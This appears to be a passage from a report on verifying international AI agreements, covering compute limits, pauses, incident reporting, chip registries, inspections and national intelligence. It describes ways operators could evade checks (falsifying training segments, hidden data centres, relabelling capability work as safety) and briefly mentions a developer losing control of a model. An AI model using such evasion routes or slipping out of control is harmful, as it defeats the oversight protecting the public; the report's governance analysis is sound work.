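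The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, one participant called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another replied that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If so, a cap at that level would still have applied to the most capable models of 2026, though probably not to later models of equal ability.

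Even an accurate total for training compute can mislead, because the same amount of compute can improve a model more in one stage of training than in another. A model first learns from large amounts of text (pretraining), then practises tasks and receives rewards for good results (reinforcement learning). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, yet improved the model far more per operation.

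OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on a different measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Each developer would adopt common limits and promise not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but found that loss did not track ability closely. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures, in which GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Developers could also easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Outsiders would need the developer's help to measure the loss of an unreleased model, whereas they can count chips from a distance.

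#### A pause

A complete shutdown is the easiest pause to detect, because a large data centre that stops drawing power also stops giving off heat. But developers would be unlikely to agree to stop serving their customers. If they pause only training, power use, cooling and staffing may look much the same as before, and they may keep releasing products for months using models they have already trained.

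Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that almost any rule short of switching off the chips requires audited reports on how developers use them. The reports would separate research that makes models more capable from safety research and customer work. Without audits, a developer could classify capability research as safety research, and the line between them is often unclear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first public figure for its own compute allocation, and the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could monitor that figure.

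A short pause can be a reasonable risk even without verification. A state that stops for one month while its rival continues loses about a month of progress, but one that stops for two years may never catch up. The parties could start with a short pause and renew it, so that each risks only one term's progress at a time.

#### A ban on certain uses

This rule most resembles those in the Convention because victims may complain, even if nobody can show whether a person or a model chose the target.

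The United States and China reached a political understanding of this kind in Shenzhen in November 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but that neither side explained how this would work. A country can see where an incoming missile came from, but not whether an officer weighed the decision to launch it or merely confirmed an AI's recommendation.

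#### Safety testing and incident reports

Anyone with access to a released model can run tests on it and compare the results with the developer's, which makes false claims about a public model risky. But a developer may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A developer could also run ten tests and publish the best three, and outsiders would need the records of all ten to notice.

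Incident reporting is the easiest rule to accept on trust. If a rival conceals an accident, the other parties lose a chance to learn from it, but they are not much weaker for having reported their own. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a first dialogue for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). But when a country reports no accidents, other governments cannot tell whether it had none or concealed them. A concealed incident could also be the first sign that a developer is losing control of a model, in which case the loss to the other parties would be significant.

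### How outsiders could verify the rules

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit described how states could verify limits on training by monitoring chips. The proposals from 2025 and 2026 develop this approach in much more detail, and most combine several steps.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a registry in which owners report their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator and update the entry after each sale. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from the factory to its installation. They consider this technically feasible now because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry would do little to reveal chips that buyers obtained before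 it opened and do not declare.

At 40% of full speed, the site can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. Its operator declares training and customer services that account for 1.5 × 10^25 of them. Power meters show that the chips were busy all month, so a quarter of the work is missing from the declaration. The operator might blame inefficient software for the gap, so inspectors also need a good estimate of how efficiently each declared task should run.

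Inspectors can check whether a declared training run took place by repeating parts of it on computers that both sides trust. If the operator divides the run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 20, inspectors who repeat 100 segments at random have an 88% chance of choosing at least one false one. The method works only if repeating a genuine segment gives matching results. An operator may also design data or code to pass the test, and researchers still have to develop ways to detect this.

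*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to collect evidence about compliance and three that rely on people. Each of these "layers" could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully. The table gives the paper's assessment.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Some versions are already common | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that the parties may not trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
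| Taps on the network between chips | Could fit existing chips after further development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated workloads | Could fit existing chips after further development | Needs trusted computers for the analysis; technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready | Depend on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are |
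| Interviews with staff | Ready | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Ready, and possible without consent | Adversarial; other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that states determined to cheat could probably get around the three technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A secret project needs skilled engineers, any of whom might reveal it, though an authoritarian government can do a great deal to discourage them.

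**Sending inspectors.** The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) goes furthest, requiring its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. If the treaty's technical body could not be sure that a cluster was complying, the operator would have to switch off the chips, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. A shutdown would be expensive for the operator, but inspectors can confirm that chips are off much more easily than they can determine what running chips are computing.

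Even if all these steps work perfectly at declared sites, a hidden site can still train the forbidden model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms and treats covert projects as a separate target. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to be the first part of the problem to become unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation falls. However, if states track all new chips, they need to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement begins.

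The proposals differ somewhat in optimism. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some of them on existing hardware. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, emphasises that the methods vary in maturity and need joint testing. These views are compatible if states begin with simple rules, such as a limit on very large training runs at declared sites.

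Inspectors may be as hard to find as verification technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI methods also change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

Access does not guarantee a clear answer either. Much of the confidential evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain how to combine it. An inspector from a rival country would face the same uncertainty, with less goodwill between the two sides.

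Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Reports on chip use may reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, and improved AI can extract more from the same data. A government that fears this will release less, so its rival will have more doubts and ask for more access. Daley recommends designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can confirm exactly what the inspectors collected, but considers this unproven against a state.

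### Whether national intelligence is enough

Some authors think that national intelligence, including satellite surveillance, could provide most of the verification. Baker and colleagues list it among the layers that could each, in principle, be enough on their own, though they call its effectiveness unclear.

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors take a more confrontational approach, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that sees a rival making a dangerous bid for dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter the bid. They believe this deterrence arises naturally from the race and needs no treaty, although communication and verification would make it more stable.

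Deterrence through the threat of sabotage requires each state to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that supporters underestimate how hard this is. A state will not sabotage a hidden project it has overlooked, and it might attack without cause if it mistakes an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. Outside estimates of training compute have already been too high in some cases.

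Intelligence also persuades fewer people than an inspection does. Acton (2014) wrote in *International Verification and Intelligence* that the two have complementary strengths, because international inspectors have the legitimacy to enter sites and confirm or refute an accusation, while intelligence services can help them decide where to look. The British and American experts who visited Soviet biological institutes in 1991 needed both access and intelligence, since a defector had told them what to ask.

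A treaty can help intelligence services without admitting inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means, and seven that forbid concealment. All were in bilateral treaties. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit disguised or underground data centres, so that a hidden site would be a violation even if nobody knew what it was computing. Such a rule would do little about a site with 1,000 chips, which is small enough to go unnoticed with little or no disguise.

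### The case for starting without verification

The best argument for an unverified agreement is that a verified one may come too late. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Daley recounts that they never closed the gap. Instead, they signed a treaty that year excluding underground tests, the ones that required intrusive verification. A group of scientists later spent two decades developing methods that became part of the verification system for the complete ban of 1996. AI developers release new models every few months, so a similar delay could make an agreement pointless.

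An unverified agreement could also attract more members. A government can sign it without opening its military data centres, building an inspectorate or fearing that inspectors will steal its best model. That could be very important for the United States and China, whose participation matters more than that of a hundred states with few chips. Their two understandings in the autumn of 2026 took only a few months to arrange, though neither restricts training.

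Promises can also change behaviour that nobody inspects. Once a government has publicly accepted a rule, its officials can cite the rule in internal arguments and its engineers have a clear reason to report a breach. The American army cancelled its laser rifle in the same month that states adopted the ban on blinding lasers. An agreed definition of a training run or an incident would also be useful if inspections were added later, since inspectors cannot check a rule whose terms the parties interpret differently.

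Finally, the parties could start with a simple agreement and add verification when they trust each other more or have better technology. *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, develops an ambitious version of this idea. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, the United States and China hurriedly make a crude stopgap deal, then build it into a mature regime in which each lets the other see all its AI research. *Plan A* includes plans for verification, so it supports starting with a rough deal, but not relying on trust permanently.

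The Convention's history suggests that an agreement made without verification is unlikely to gain it later. Governments repeatedly proposed inquiries between 1980 and 2005 but never adopted one. The compliance mechanism they adopted in 2006 cannot establish a violation if the accused state objects, and they have not added any power to investigate since. Trust did not grow as more states joined, and each new member gained a veto.

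Efforts to strengthen other treaties after they took effect had better results. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave their organisation the power to identify attackers in 2018, 21 years after the treaty took effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger model for inspections in 1997, after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Both organisations already had inspectors and could decide by vote, and in both cases a scandal had exposed a gap in their powers. An AI agreement that starts with neither inspectors nor voting would be much more like the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

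An AI agreement could still avoid one of the Convention's mistakes. Under the Convention, a state that blocked an inquiry still benefited from the other parties' commitments. An AI agreement could instead expire after two years unless the parties had adopted a verification annex, so a state that blocked the annex would also free its rival from the agreement's limits. However, the agreement could lapse just as the models became most dangerous, and a state that expected to be ahead by then might welcome that.

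Some verification measures also become harder to add the longer they are delayed. An agreement could add network taps later, once the engineering improves, but a chip registry that opens late will miss chips already sold. Diverting 1% of Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 would have given buyers enough computing power for two hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and each site could have completed a run of 10^25 operations in a month.
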